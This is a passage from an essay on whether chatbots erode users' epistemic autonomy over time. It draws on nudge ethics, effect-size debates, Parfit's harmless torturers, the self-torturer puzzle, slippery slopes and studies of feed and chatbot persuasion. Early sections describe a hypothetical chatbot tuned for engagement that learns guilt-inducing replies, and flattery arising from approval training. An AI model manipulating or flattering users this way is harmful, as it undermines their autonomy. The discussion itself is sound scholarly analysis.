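Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires intent. People expect causes they can't see to affect them, but they don't expect somebody to be meddling. On this view, Ines's chatbot didn't manipulate her, because nobody intended its bias against rent control.

Software can nevertheless produce output that we would call manipulative if a person had written it. Suppose a company wants its chatbot's conversations to last longer. Its engineers write a program that tries many ways of ending a reply and measures how long users stay. Some endings offer a useful follow-up question, while others make the user feel guilty about leaving or hint that she will miss something. The program records only the length of the conversation, so it can't distinguish a guilty user from an interested one. It shows the endings that keep users longest more often, generates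 variations on them and tests again. After thousands of rounds, the chatbot may be very good at inducing guilt, although no engineer wrote or approved a guilt-inducing line.

This example is imaginary, but companies have used similar messages on purpose. Susser and colleagues describe how drivers who tried to log off of Uber's app might see a message that they were $10 away from making $330. The target was arbitrary, and the message exploited people's preoccupation with goals. A program that tested messages at random and selected the ones that kept drivers on the road could end up with the same message. Tuning a chatbot on people's ratings can likewise produce sycophancy that nobody planned.

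Some philosophers think a person can manipulate others with very little intent. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and that seems to be their purpose, though Joan doesn't consciously plan it. A program doesn't have even unconscious motives like Joan's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several responses. One could drop the requirement of intent, keep it and deny that programs manipulate, or say that programs manipulate in a looser sense. One could also apply Klenk's definition, which the guilt-inducing program easily meets because nothing in it is sensitive to whether users have a reason to stay.

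Another option is to attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care. This fits what happens after launch, when the engineers can read the guilt-inducing endings they may not have foreseen. If they read them and keep them because the metrics are good, the company is at least reckless, and it is hard to argue that nobody is manipulating anyone. Intent matters less for the user's autonomy, since the endings affect her in the same way whether or not anyone planned them.

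### The dispute over nudges

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler use the word "nudge" for a change in how choices are presented that predictably alters what people do without forbidding any option or much affecting its cost. For example, a cafeteria manager puts fruit at eye level, or an employer enrols staff in a pension and lets them opt out. A surgeon can get more patients to agree to an operation by saying that 90% survive it rather than that 10% die.

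Defenders of nudging argue that it is unavoidable. The surgeon has to mention one figure first, and some item has to be at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. Jones takes advantage of the crowding to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse Jones for bumping his rival on purpose.

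The philosopher Neil Levy offers a different defence of many nudges, arguing that they give people reasons. An employee enrolled in a pension by default can take this as a recommendation from someone who has probably thought about pensions more than she has. A surgeon who chooses to mention the survival rate rather than the death rate suggests that she favours the operation. In Levy's view, people who respond to such hints are responding to evidence, even if they don't notice that they are doing so, and these nudges therefore don't bypass their reason.

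Levy's argument works best where the person who sets the default knows the subject and wants to help. A pre-ticked box for travel insurance is also a sort of recommendation, but it is mainly evidence that the airline makes money from insurance. The same problem arises when a chatbot lists one option first. The user is right to give the order some weight if the option comes first because it suits her, but not if it comes first because raters happened to like answers in that order.

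Susser and colleagues count a nudge as manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. By this test, they don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, but they are less sure about Minnesota telling residents that 90% of them paid their taxes. The statement was true, but readers may not have seen its purpose. Susser and colleagues also worry more about influence the more precisely it targets one person's weaknesses, which most cafeteria-type nudges don't do because they treat everyone alike.

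### Koralus on nudging by AI

Koralus rejects the claim that nudges are inevitable. Every city has a layout, but that doesn't make urban planning inevitable, since many old cities grew without a planner. Wording also makes little difference to many choices. He cites a 2022 analysis by Maier and colleagues that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. If ordinary nudges are that weak, Koralus's fear of AI nudges depends on what changes when nudges become personal and cover most of life.

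Personalized nudges make it harder to hold anyone accountable. People can argue about whether a warning belongs on a bottle of lemonade because they all see the same one, but if an assistant steers each user differently, users have no shared experience to complain about. A notice that the assistant "may contain nudges in the public interest" would do little to help.

Koralus also thinks that constant steering stops people from learning. Every nudge relies on some model of how the world works, and when that model shapes most of people's decisions, they get fewer chances to discover where it is wrong. For example, for much of the twentieth century, many employees could sensibly accept whatever pension came with the job. When the pension system changed, people who had never had to plan were poorly prepared to start.

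Koralus's most relevant worry for the boiling frog argument is that reliance on AI may reinforce itself. People partly find out what they value by making decisions, so an assistant that takes part in most of their decisions could shape the standards they use to judge later ones, including whether to keep using it. Losses would then compound, as the accumulation premise requires. Koralus presents this as a risk and has no data on how often it happens.

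He proposes that AI agents should ask questions as a good philosophy tutor does. The proposal rests on a theory of when a changed opinion is still one's own. A judgment is in what he calls erotetic equilibrium (from the Greek for "question") if considering any further question from a suitable range wouldn't change it. For example, when he is in a hurry, he might order fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, and on reflection he would still want them. If the delivery app shows him what is most popular in his area, he may order that instead for fear of missing out, which isn't a reason he would stand by. The app has then moved him away from a choice that further questions wouldn't have changed.

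A tutor, by contrast, makes sure her student has faced the main questions about a subject but leaves him to answer them, and he may finish the course without knowing what she thinks. An agent built this way might ask Ines what a supporter of rent control would say to the argument she has just read. Koralus wants the questions to come from many communities of inquirers, not one company. He also wants strict privacy, so that users don't censor their own thinking.

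Questions can also mislead. Koralus concedes that a sophist can look like a philosopher, and requires that the agent itself be seeking the truth. Much of the difficulty then lies in building such an agent and checking that it does seek the truth. If users choose which communities supply their questions, some will choose communities that never ask the awkward ones. Many people also consult a chatbot because they don't want a tutorial, and the proposal hasn't been tested, so it isn't known whether users would keep using such an agent.

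### Fluency and trust

A chatbot might get past its users' caution even without nudging them. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) starts from the theory of epistemic vigilance, which Dan Sperber and colleagues proposed in 2010. According to this theory, people watch for signs of incompetence or bad faith as they take in what others tell them, and provisionally accept it if they see none.

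Some of these signs are informative only because they take humans effort to produce. A person who speaks fluently about tax law has usually studied it, and one who patiently attends to your particular problem has usually decided to care about it. A language model can produce fluent and attentive text almost effortlessly, whether or not the content is right. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals" because the chatbot really is fluent and helpful, but these qualities don't indicate what they would in a person. The chatbot also has no visible stake in the outcome, as a salesman does, although the company behind it may have one.

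He adds two other reasons a user's vigilance may fail. She may ask the chatbot whether an argument is good, which leaves both the work and the checking to the chatbot. Training on approval also produces flattery without the scheming that usually exposes a flatterer.

Maynard says that nobody has tested the hypothesis directly. Support for its parts varies. Experiments by Fazio and colleagues found that people judge statements to be truer when they are easy to process, even when they know better, but those experiments weren't about chatbots. Gerlich's 2025 study of 666 people found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, but this could equally mean that people who think less critically use AI more. Maynard also cites a study of nearly 77,000 people on AI persuasion, but it measured short-term changes in attitude on particular topics, not whether people had become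 less vigilant.

People may also adapt, as they did when they learned to discount advertising over the twentieth century. Maynard expects more caution from users who know the subject, compare sources or have caught the chatbot in clear mistakes. He speculates that sophisticated users might be more vulnerable, because they use AI more, trust their ability to spot errors and are good at defending beliefs they have formed. But they would presumably also catch more mistakes, so they could easily turn out to be less vulnerable.

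Maynard doesn't regard any of this as manipulation, since he is writing about systems that developers design to be helpful. But it comes close to what Susser and colleagues describe, and lacks only the intent. They say that hidden influence can work by defeating assumptions that are usually reliable, and one such assumption is that fluent people know their subject.

### A series of innocent steps

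The boiling frog argument raises the question of whether a long series of influences can be manipulative when no single one is. None of the four definitions settles this directly.

Nagging suggests that it can. A teenager who asks once for a new phone isn't nagging, but one who asks forty times is, even if he uses the same words each time. If Janice's father had told her once that he would worry, he would have been telling her honestly how he felt, which she might well want to take into account. By Sunday evening he was telling her nothing new and only adding to her guilt. Sunstein, in *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*, similarly describes "sludge", the needless obstacles that organisations put in people's way, as "manipulation by a thousand cuts". Twenty extra forms, each only a nuisance, can keep someone paying for a subscription she wants to cancel.

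Each definition can be stretched to cover a series of answers. Ines could inspect any one of her chatbot's answers about housing, but the bias shows only across hundreds of them, and she never compares them. Two hundred true statements about the housing shortage can also leave her with the false belief that there is little to say on the other side, and a false belief falls short of Noggle's ideal.

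Sunstein's definition gives perhaps the best case, because how much reflection is sufficient depends on what is at stake. Giving up on public housing needs far more reflection than choosing a phrase for a cover letter, which needs hardly any. If the large decision is split into a hundred small ones, Ines can give each of them the thought it deserves without ever thinking about the large one.

Those who deny that many small acts of persuasion can add up to manipulation can point to education. A law degree changes how students think through thousands of small influences. If every lecture gave them good reasons and they weighed those reasons, it is hard to see how the lectures together could be anything other than persuasion.

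They can also dispute the examples. Perhaps each of the father's remarks already put a little improper pressure on Janice, so the weekend was a series of small wrongs rather than innocent steps. This fits well with Cohen's view that manipulation comes in degrees. A critic of chatbots would then have to find something slightly wrong with the individual answers.

A third reason for answering no is that the father had an aim, which made his remarks parts of one effort. Three years of replies to unrelated questions, with no aim behind them, may not count as one influence.

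The comparison with weather is the weakest of these replies, because the same training tilted all of Ines's answers, and the developer could have measured and corrected the tilt. A company that checks each answer for accuracy but never examines the combined effect of thousands of them is indifferent, in Klenk's sense, to whether the whole series gives its users good reasons.

The comparison with education is harder to answer, but it doesn't show that every series of small influences is free of manipulation. A lecturer who spends a year accurately presenting only one side of a dispute misleads her students, though no single lecture does. A series should be judged by whether its steps together represent the reasons on each side fairly, and they can fail to do so even when each step is fair on its own. This happens only if the omissions keep favouring the same side.

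## How small effects add up, cancel out or fade

Even if every answer Ines reads about housing leans the same way, her opinion may not change much. Each answer's effect may wear off before she reads the next, or she may get used to the chatbot's slant and discount it. According to the accumulation premise, small losses instead add up or compound. Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about when a small measured effect becomes a large one, and philosophers have several puzzles about individually harmless steps that together lead to a terrible outcome. Both debates help show what must be true for the premise to hold.

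### Skill and luck in baseball

In *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, Abelson (1985) asked how much a baseball player's skill affects whether he gets a hit in a single turn at bat. Major league players get a hit in about 27% of their turns, with a standard deviation between players of about 2.5 percentage points. The variance due to skill is .025 squared, or .000625. The total variance of a yes-or-no event that happens 27% of the time is .27 × .73, or about .197. Skill's share of the variance is .000625 / .197, or about a third of 1%.

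Abelson then asked students and staff in Yale's psychology department, who were familiar with this kind of statistic, to guess the figure. The median of their 61 guesses was 25%, about 75 times too high. Even the difference in skill between a very good batter, who gets a hit 32% of the time, and a poor one, at 22%, explains only 1.3% of what happens in a single turn at bat.

Skill still obviously matters in baseball. Funder and Ozer (2019) point out in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* that a typical player bats about 550 times a season. Good and bad luck largely cancel out over that many turns, while skill pushes in the same direction every time. If we put 550 turns into Abelson's formula, skill explains about 64% of the variance in players' season averages.

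Funder and Ozer think much of life works this way. They imagine an agreeable student who moves into a college dormitory, and whose agreeableness has a correlation of only .05 with whether any one encounter goes well. On this scale, 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and the correlation between a batter's skill and the result of a single turn at bat is about .056. If the student has 20 encounters a day, she will have had 550 in less than a month, and by then her popularity should be as noticeable as a good batter's record at the end of a season. Abelson suggested that the persuasive effects of advertising and the effects of teaching might also accumulate. If a chatbot's effects do too, a small effect in a one-hour experiment could greatly understate the effect over three years.

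But a batter's 550th turn is much like his first. His hits add up without making him more skilful, so the example shows how consequences accumulate, not whether a person changes. In another of Funder and Ozer's examples, a woman dislikes her job and comes home each evening tired and slightly more likely to quarrel with her husband. She recovers by morning. After two years, or nearly 550 working days, the quarrels may have damaged her marriage, although her self-control is no worse on the last evening than on the first.

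Influence from chatbots could do lasting harm in the same way. If a chatbot's answer about careers sways Ines for only a day, but she turns down a job with a housing association that day, the answer has a lasting effect on her life. A critic who relied on such cases would need to show that Ines's swayed decisions are hard to reverse and tend to be worse than the ones she would otherwise have made, but not that her epistemic autonomy declines from year to year. This argument differs from the boiling frog argument and is in some ways easier to defend.

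### The demand for evidence

Funder and Ozer concede that some effects don't accumulate. Other psychologists worry that their colleagues remember that small effects can matter but forget this caveat. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues looked at 48 papers that cited a 2021 defence of small effects by Götz and colleagues. Of these, 31 cited it to argue that an effect was important, and none considered arguments that the effect might be unimportant.

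Anvari and colleagues list several things that can stop a small effect from growing:

- Habituation: people respond less to something the more often they meet it. The hundredth compliment from a chatbot probably pleases less than the first.
- Counteracting responses: people who feel pushed may push back. A user who notices that her chatbot always praises her may start asking it for criticism.
- Homeostasis: some things return to a set point. People's happiness, for example, often drifts back towards its old level after a change in their circumstances.
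- Interaction with the setting: an effect found in one group may vanish or reverse in another. When American agencies tried out marriage programmes based on research with middle-class couples on poorer couples, the results ranged from positive at one site, through nothing at six others, to negative at an eighth.

They also list ways effects can grow, including repetition and chains of further consequences. They ask anyone who says that a small effect matters to name the processes that would enlarge it and explain why opposing processes won't outweigh them, which would make the claim testable.

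This demand is reasonable, as a well-known case shows. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people pair, for example, black or white faces with pleasant or unpleasant words. Its defenders have argued that the small effects it detects become important because they accumulate. *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* (Primbs, Pennington and colleagues, 2022) replies that researchers have neither shown this accumulation nor specified how it would happen. The claim is plausible and often repeated, and it may be true, but it hasn't been established.

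A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. Primbs and colleagues borrow Ferguson's example of a bulletproof vest, which barely changes the average person's chance of dying, because hardly anyone gets shot, but greatly reduces it for people who do. Similarly, Funder and Ozer note that a programme that raised students' grades by an average of a tenth of a point on a four-point scale might have raised grades by a full point for a tenth of the students and done nothing for the rest. If chatbots weaken the judgment of one user in ten, the harm to those users would look trivial in a study that reported only the average over all users, even if the study ran for years.

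### A simple model

A small model shows how much depends on whether effects fade. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a 100-point scale measures how far a chatbot has shifted a person, perhaps in her support for a policy or in how often she accepts its answers without checking. Each week's use adds a push *e*, and a share *d* of the existing shift fades. Next week's shift is then

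(1 − *d*) × this week's shift + *e*.

Let *e* be 0.1 points, far too little for anyone to notice. The table gives the shift, in points, under four different assumptions.

| | 4 weeks | 26 weeks | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fades | 0.4 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| 10% fades each week | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% fades, but the shift feeds itself at 12% a week | 0.4 | 3.4 | 9.0 | 34.2 |
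| Nothing fades, but each push goes in a random direction (typical size) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

If nothing fades, the pushes add up. If 10% of the shift fades each week, it levels off at 1 point, because the weekly loss at that level is 0.1 points, the same as the weekly push. A person could then use the chatbot for forty years and never move more than a point. If she stopped, half of the shift would disappear in about seven weeks. In general, the shift levels off at *e* divided by *d*.

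A shift reinforces itself if people become easier to move the further they have moved. For example, someone who has come to trust a chatbot may consult it more often and check it less. Rini's claim that deferential chatbots weaken self-control describes this kind of process, and so does Koralus's worry that an assistant could shape the standards by which people judge it. If this feedback adds 12% of the existing shift each week while 10% fades, the shift grows by a net 2% a week on top of the push. It reaches about 9 points after one year and 34 after two. Growth at this rate couldn't last three years, because the shift would by then pass 100 points, the end of the scale. With feedback of 8% a week instead, the shift would level off at 5 points. To show that a shift would keep growing, a critic therefore has to show that the feedback is stronger than the fading, not just that it exists.

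If the pushes go in random directions, they mostly cancel out, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of weeks. But the habit of accepting answers without checking them can still grow stronger. If a chatbot pushes Ines towards rent control one week and away from it the next, her politics may end up where they were, but she strengthens that habit if she accepts both answers unchecked.

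Under the first three assumptions in the table, scores shift by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4 points after four weeks. No realistic experiment could tell these shifts apart, although after two years the largest is more than thirty times the smallest. Funder and Ozer note that it takes about 1,500 people to distinguish a correlation of .05 from zero, and a weekly push of 0.1 points is a much smaller effect. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a simple comparison of two groups would need about 630,000 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting one week's push. If nothing fades, a comparison after a year would need only about 230 in each. Long studies are hard to run, but they are the only practical way to detect effects this small.

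Researchers who wanted to know which assumption is right would have to measure several things:

- Fading: they could take the chatbot away from some users and test them repeatedly over the following months. Follow-ups in persuasion experiments offer a rough guide for opinions, though not for habits or skills.
- Feedback: they could assign people at random to six months of heavy or light use, then give everyone the same week of exposure. If the heavy users moved further in that week, the shift would be feeding itself. If they moved less, they would be showing habituation.
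- Direction: they could check whether the pushes on one person agree with each other from week to week and topic to topic.

They would also need a comparison group with a realistic alternative to the chatbot, because people's opinions and habits drift for other reasons too.

### The harmless torturers

Even if the losses add up, it can seem puzzling that a series of harmless conversations could do serious harm. Derek Parfit gives an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that is meant to remove this kind of doubt. Each of a thousand torturers turns a switch a thousand times on a machine attached to his own victim. No victim can feel the difference a single turn makes, but after a thousand turns he is in agony. The torturers then reorganise so that each presses one button, which turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes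 any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

Parfit thinks the torturers obviously still act wrongly, and offers two explanations. Perhaps pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, in which case each torturer adds a tiny amount to the pain of a thousand people. Or perhaps an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because the agent knows it belongs to a set of acts that together cause great suffering.

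It is therefore a bad argument to defend chatbots by saying that no single conversation harmed Ines. A company whose chatbot has answered her a thousand times can't even compare itself to one of the harmless torturers, because it gave every one of those answers itself. Only companies that each contribute a little to a total that none of them controls can use the torturers' excuse. Parfit's emphasis on what people know also matters, because the torturers know exactly what a thousand turns of the switch will do, while a developer may not know whether a thousand answers have any effect.

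However, the example doesn't support the accumulation premise, because Parfit stipulates that the turns add up. If the machines lost a tenth of their current between turns, the victims would never feel more than a mild tingle.

### The self-torturer

Unlike Parfit's victims, who have no say in what happens to them, chatbot users mostly choose each step, so their situation is closer to a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring ones. Once a week he may try out all the settings, after which he can move up by one and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. Moving up seems sensible every week, since he gains money and feels no worse. But at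 setting 1,000 he would be in excruciating pain, and he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

His preferences form a loop, because he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet prefers 0 to 1,000. Quinn thought most people were like him in some way. One more bite of food gives pleasure without visibly changing anyone's figure, but many bites do change it. The student who began by asking ChatGPT to tidy her emails may be in the same position if each request saves her time and does her almost no harm.

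Defenders of standard choice theory, which requires consistent preferences, answer that some of the steps must be mistakes. The blog *Philosophy, et cetera* (2016) argues that if a hundred small increases in pain do more harm in total than a hundred payments do good, then the average increase does more harm than the average payment does good, so at least one of the trades was bad. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, compares the case to pollution. A little pollution may be worth the goods that come with it and a lot isn't, so at some level in between, another unit starts to do more harm than good. The self-torturer likewise has a best setting, and past it he should refuse the money even though he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next.

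He might doubt that a difference he can't feel is real. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest that he try the settings many times in random order and describe each one. If he calls one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next one 96% of the time, the record is evidence of a difference he can't feel in a single trial. The same kind of evidence could help chatbot users. No student can tell whether one more chatbot-written outline has made her worse at planning essays, but a study of ten thousand students might detect such an effect.

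Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, find the standard answer unconvincing. They hold that someone offered a single step, with no others to follow, ought to take it, which would be false if the step were a mistake. They also give an example with identical steps, in which each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Many smokers think the pleasures of smoking can't make up for the disease, but they would still rather smoke the next cigarette. Since every choice is the same, there is no point in the series where smoking another cigarette stops being worth it.

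A defender of choice theory can reply that if every cigarette brings the same pleasure and the same risk, and the total pleasure doesn't justify the total risk, then no single cigarette was worth smoking. The smoker just finds this hard to believe about the one he is about to smoke.

The cigarette example also shows how harm can add up without gradual change. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 (an invented figure) starts a damaging episode like the "waking up" conversations that people sent to Schneider. Someone who has 20 conversations a week for five years would then have about a 40% chance of such an episode. That would be a serious risk, but the boiling frog is a poor image for it because the earlier conversations wouldn't have changed her at all.

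Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution relies on what they call vague projects, which have no definite point of completion and no single moment that is essential to them. Someone writing a book can always read one more newspaper article, since no single article will stop her from finishing. But if she reasons this way every time, she will never finish the book. They conclude that a pattern of choices can be irrational even if no choice in it is. The self-torturer has two such projects, making money and living a life fairly free of pain. To pursue both, he must stop at some acceptable point, and he may rationally refuse a payment he would otherwise have every reason to take.

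According to White (2017), the most common solution is to plan a reasonable stopping point at the start and stick to it. Michael Bratman defends a version of this because he thinks someone who abandons his plan can expect to continue to the last setting and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why he should expect that. If he planned to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26, he is $10,000 richer and feels the same, and it is hard to see what he did wrong.

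Chrisoula Andreou (2015) argues in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* that the usual description of the puzzle is misleading and that the case reveals a neglected side of practical reasoning. As Budolfson explains her later book *Choosing Well*, people rank options against each other but also sort them into categories, such as terrible or fantastic, and a rational person doesn't end up in a low category when a higher one was available. The self-torturer may therefore stop at a fantastic setting even though he prefers the next one up. Budolfson replies that choice theory can explain the categories too, since the fantastic settings are just those near the peak.

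All of these solutions allow a series of steps to end badly even though each step looks fine to the person taking it, so the boiling frog argument depends little on which one is correct. But they suggest different remedies. If choice theory is right, the student needs better information about what she loses with each request. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, even perfect information about the next request may not help, and she would do better to look at her whole term and make sure it includes enough essays that she planned herself.

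Budolfson's practical advice is to keep going until you can tell that you are past the best point, and then stop. This is sensible for the self-torturer, who can try out every setting each week and whose pain doesn't affect his ability to judge pain. It is riskier for a chatbot user whose judgment may itself be declining. But she may be able to undo the change, while the self-torturer can't turn his dial back. If her skills return after a month or two without the chatbot, going slightly too far does her little harm. So the seriousness of her predicament depends largely on how much of the loss fades once she stops.

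### Where the harm begins

If Ines no longer thinks independently about rent control, nobody can say which conversation made the difference. This resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, or sorites. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so it seems to follow that there are no heaps. That conclusion is absurd, but philosophers still disagree about which step is wrong.

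Some think Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer is just a version of the sorites paradox, the paradox of the heap. Elson argues in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that if vague projects are only instances of this paradox, they give us no reason to revise choice theory. Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that Quinn's puzzle depends on the paradox, but Elson thinks their argument for this fails.

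In either case, Ines may have lost something even without a sharp boundary, just as a man can go bald without there being a hair whose loss made him bald. But our inability to identify a moment of harm isn't evidence that harm has occurred. To show that it has, the critic has to compare points that lie far apart, such as Ines at 24 and at 27, and find a clear difference between them.

People can also draw a line where the boundary is vague. Duncan MacIntosh suggests that the self-torturer pick a stopping point at random from a region that is clearly safe. A student could similarly decide to write every third essay without help. Every fourth might do just as well, but an arbitrary rule that she keeps is more useful to her than searching for the exact point at which help becomes harmful.

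### Slippery slopes

Critics might dismiss the boiling frog argument as a slippery-slope argument, which many people regard as a fallacy. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh thinks people are too quick both to accept such arguments and to reject them. In *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, he describes people who make these arguments as opposing step A, which may be harmless or even good, because they think it makes a much worse step B more likely. Their claim is about psychology. People could logically accept A and refuse B, since the two are different, but in practice they may not.

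In the fallacious version, as in the paradox of the heap, anyone who accepts A must end up at B because no sharp line separates them. A sound version has to include a mechanism that would lead people from A to B. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, describes several. One is cost-lowering, where taking A makes B cheaper. A city that has paid for street cameras can add face recognition for much less than a city without them. Similarly, once a user has set up a chatbot account and let the chatbot store notes about her life, each further task takes less effort to hand over.

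The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022) gives a less obvious mechanism. Suppose marijuana is legal, and voters fall into three equal groups. The first wants it to stay legal but, if it is banned, would rather have strict enforcement than a law that people ignore. The second wants a ban with light enforcement, but would rather keep marijuana legal than see strict enforcement. The third wants a strict ban and would settle for a light one. The second and third groups vote together for a light ban and win. Then the first and third groups vote together for strict enforcement, so the second group's vote for a light ban has helped bring about the result it liked least.

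A single person with preferences like these can slide in the same way. For example, someone might decide to use a chatbot for research but check everything it tells her. After a month, she finds that checking takes as long as doing the research herself. She would rather do the research alone than use the chatbot carelessly, but several of her half-finished projects now depend on it, so she keeps using it and stops checking. Careful use was a reasonable choice, but it wasn't stable. Researchers could look for this pattern by recording how often new users check answers in their first and sixth months.

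Even when the mechanism is plausible, the harm at the end of a long slippery slope occurs only if every stage happens. If a student has an 80% chance of moving from each stage of reliance to the next, her chance of making four such moves is only about 41%. To be a good reason to avoid the first step, the harm must be bad enough, after allowing for that probability, to outweigh the step's benefits.

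The boiling frog argument can draw on two different processes, accumulation and slippage. In the model, if effects neither fade nor feed back, the shift grows steadily by accumulation alone, and no week's push makes the next week's larger. Slippage, the process behind a slippery slope, requires feedback, where each shift makes further shifts more likely.

Refusing every first step would also have a downside. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* uses the term "slippery slope inefficiency" for the loss that occurs when people give up a good option A because they fear it will lead to B. Volokh suggests that they can sometimes avoid this loss by coupling one proposal with another. For instance, a university that lets students use chatbots for outlines could also set a handwritten exam at the end of term, which would give students a reason to keep planning some essays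 themselves.

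## How feeds, chatbots and writing assistants change opinions

Researchers have mostly studied these effects through large but short experiments. They switch the ranking of a social media feed on or off for some weeks, have people discuss politics with a chatbot for ten minutes, or give them a writing assistant whose suggestions favor one side. Opinions often change, but it is less clear how long the changes last, because few researchers have gone back to check. Nobody has followed a chatbot user for three years to see how the chatbot affects their politics.

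### Feeds

X, formerly Twitter, offers users two feeds. The chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. The algorithmic feed, the default, reorders those posts, hides some and adds others from accounts the user doesn't follow. In 2023, posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed.

Schneider claims that emotional posts favour non-deliberative learning. She therefore expects people who see many such posts to overestimate how common alarming events are and to see politics as "us versus them". Researchers can test this. If she is right, people whose feeds stop favouring such posts should become less hostile to the other side.

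Early tests did not find that social media feeds changed opinions. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave some users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that these users engaged less with the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but neither their political attitudes nor polarisation detectably changed. Related studies of how much like-minded content people saw on Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes.

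Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that switching an algorithm off may be the wrong test of its influence, because it may already have had its effect. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one gave more priority to issues that Republicans care about, such as immigration and crime (by 4.7 percentage points). They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky. People who switched the other way hardly changed.

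The researchers attribute this to changes in the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and political activists, while the share from news organisations fell from 27% to 11%. Some users began to follow conservative activists they had found this way, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in those feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who later turns the algorithm off therefore still sees much of the content it introduced.

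This matters for the accumulation premise because the influence persists in the list of accounts a user follows, not only in her memory. She may forget each post within days, but those accounts keep supplying new ones. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, since it didn't switch the algorithmic feed on and then off again for anyone. People who had chosen a chronological feed may also have reacted differently because they differed from other users, for example by wanting more control. And seven weeks is too short to tell whether opinions would have kept moving or settled once people had found the few activists they liked.

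Schneider's emotional mechanism has less support. Neither switch changed how much people disliked the opposing party. But Gauthier and colleagues describe an independent experiment on X in which researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. This did change feelings about the other party. Leaving Facebook reduced polarisation in a 2018 experiment. Hostile posts can apparently make people more hostile, even though X's ranking had no measurable effect on hostility in 2023. The change in policy views came mainly from Republicans and independents, which fits Schneider's claim that feeds tend to build on what people already believe. None of these experiments tested whether users had deliberated, and a person who decides to follow an activist may have thought about it first.

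### Conversations with chatbots

In a typical chatbot experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rate their agreement again. Researchers compare their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

The study of nearly 77,000 people that Maynard cites is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). In it, British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues, for nine minutes on average. On average across versions, the chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the same model wrote. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

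Chatbots can also change how people see politicians. Lin and colleagues had voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talk to a chatbot that supported one candidate in a national election. Even brief chats moved people towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The shifts were only a few points in the American experiment, but opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved by about 10. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect didn't depend on hiding the purpose of the conversation.

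These numbers are hard to judge without a human comparison, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) provided in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using experiments with 6,923 people. Their human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional charity canvassers did. Its lead over debaters who had since trained against it disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater.

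In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the same issues 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

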